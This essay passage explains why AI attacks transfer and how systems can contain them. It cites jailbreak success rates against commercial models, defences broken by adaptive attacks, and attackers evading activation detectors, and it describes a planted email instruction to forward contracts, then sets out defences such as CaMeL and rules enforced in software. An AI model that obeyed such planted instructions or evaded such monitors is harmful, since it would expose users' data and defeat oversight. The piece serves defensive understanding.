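Attacks transfer partly because different networks learn the same patterns from the same data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs slightly so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled each photograph with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these photographs classified 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, when guessing would have got 10 per cent. The alterations must have contained faint patterns that help to identify the classes, and any network trained on such photographs can classify more accurately by using them. No one knows of a comparable common source of weakness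 for factoring and finding short vectors in lattices.

Language models also share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreak strings using small open models and tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked on about 88 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and 54 per cent of those to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent of those to Claude 2. All these models are now long out of date. The companies blocked the published strings, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, said his team had thousands more.

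Retraining has the same limitation. A developer can add known attacks to the training data, and the model will usually resist those attacks and some similar ones, but nobody can say how far that resistance extends. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini, attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, some of which worked by retraining the model. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Replacing a model is also much harder than replacing a key, because the developer has to retest everything the model does.

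Adding detectors can at least make a successful attack less useful. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz described an experiment in which attackers tried to make a model write database queries without setting off a detector that monitored its internal activity. They evaded a single detector with little loss in the quality of the queries. With a detector at every layer, they still evaded detection, but the queries were too poor to use. Carlini thought this approach worth exploring but warned that someone might find a fundamentally different attack that evades all the detectors.

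### Rules outside the model

In early 2025, Carlini's median prediction was that models would remain about as vulnerable as they were then. He suggested building systems that tolerate a model's mistakes, as companies already tolerate mistakes by employees. For example, a programmer usually needs a colleague's approval to add code to a company's software, which protects the company against both accidents and sabotage.

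Carlini gave the example of an agent that browses the web and might type a password where it shouldn't. At the time, OpenAI's Operator would stop at a login page and ask the user what to do, but an attacker could try to persuade the model not to ask. Carlini proposed putting the rule in the ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. Before typing anything, the program checks whether the web page has marked the field as a password field. If so, it refuses and makes the user take over. The model plays no part in this check, so no prompt can override it.

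This guarantee rests on two assumptions rather than on a hard problem. Software engineers make the first every day, that a short piece of code does what its author intended. The second, that web pages mark their password fields, is less safe. Carlini pointed out that a website can build its own password box without the standard mark, and then the rule never applies. The rule also doesn't restrict the agent's other actions, such as sending a message or buying something. An operator can write rules for those too, but each one makes the agent less useful.

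Asking a person to approve every risky action works only if that person pays attention. Labenz mentioned that his backyard camera often labels a squirrel as a human, so he now ignores all its alerts. A user who has clicked "approve" two hundred times may well approve the next request without reading it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A password rule covers only one action. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, published CaMeL, a design that restricts everything an agent does after it reads text from strangers.

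Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Priya the report she asked for in her last email." CaMeL gives this sentence, but not the email, to a planning model, which writes a short program: find Priya's last email, extract the name of the report, find that file, and send it to Priya's address. A separate model reads the email and extracts the report's name. This second model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

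If the email contains a planted instruction to forward all the user's contracts to a stranger, the instruction may well fool the model that reads it. But that model can only supply a file name. The program has no step that forwards contracts to a stranger, and the email can't add one.

The attacker might still make the reading model return the name of a confidential file, which the program would then send to Priya. CaMeL also checks each action against rules the operator wrote. One rule might be that a file can go only to people who already have permission to read it. If Priya doesn't have permission, the software stops and asks the user.

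On AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks for agents, the agent completed 77 per cent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. It also processed nearly three times as much text with CaMeL. These are modest drawbacks for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. But the design suits some jobs much better than others. A user who says "do whatever this email asks" wants untrusted text to decide the plan, which CaMeL prevents. Other designs are stricter. Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six in 2025, including one in which the model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result.

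CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the software running the plan has no serious bugs, the operator's rules are right, and the user's request is honest. Engineers know how to test and repair such software, and a repair doesn't require retraining a model. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reports. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction planted in the email can still make the summary false.

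### Signed inputs in practice

An operator can also check where an input came from. The signed photographs in step three needed a limit on the attacker's changes because anyone could sign with a fresh key. Deployed systems use certificates to remove the need for that limit. In the standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, a camera signs each picture with a private key, and a trusted authority issues a certificate for that key. An attacker who alters a picture and signs it again with their own key has no certificate for it, so altering one bit is no easier than replacing the whole picture.

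The guarantee depends on signatures being hard to forge, the authorities being honest, and the camera keeping its key secret and signing only what it captures. The camera has been the weakest part, and defeating it has not required new mathematics. In 2011 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted the private signing key from a Nikon camera that used an earlier system. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a newer Nikon model would put a valid C2PA signature on a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

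The signature algorithms may need replacing too. C2PA's standard allows signatures based on P-256, so if Valsorda's inference is right, camera makers will have to change algorithms along with everyone else, and cameras that can't receive updates will be stuck with the old ones.

Signatures can also help an agent decide which emails to act on. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with a key that belongs to their domain. An agent could refuse to pay any invoice that lacks a valid signature from a supplier on the user's list. That stops a stranger from impersonating the supplier, but not someone who has broken into the supplier's email account. An operator who accepts only signed inputs from known sources also has to reject most content on the internet, including most photographs.

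Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle under £40, and a seller has posted two hundred fake reviews. The reviews contain no instructions, so CaMeL carries out the plan as written. The purchase involves no password field and breaks none of the operator's rules. Each review could carry a valid signature from the account that posted it. The £40 limit caps the loss, but only the model's judgement can stop the agent from buying the wrong kettle.
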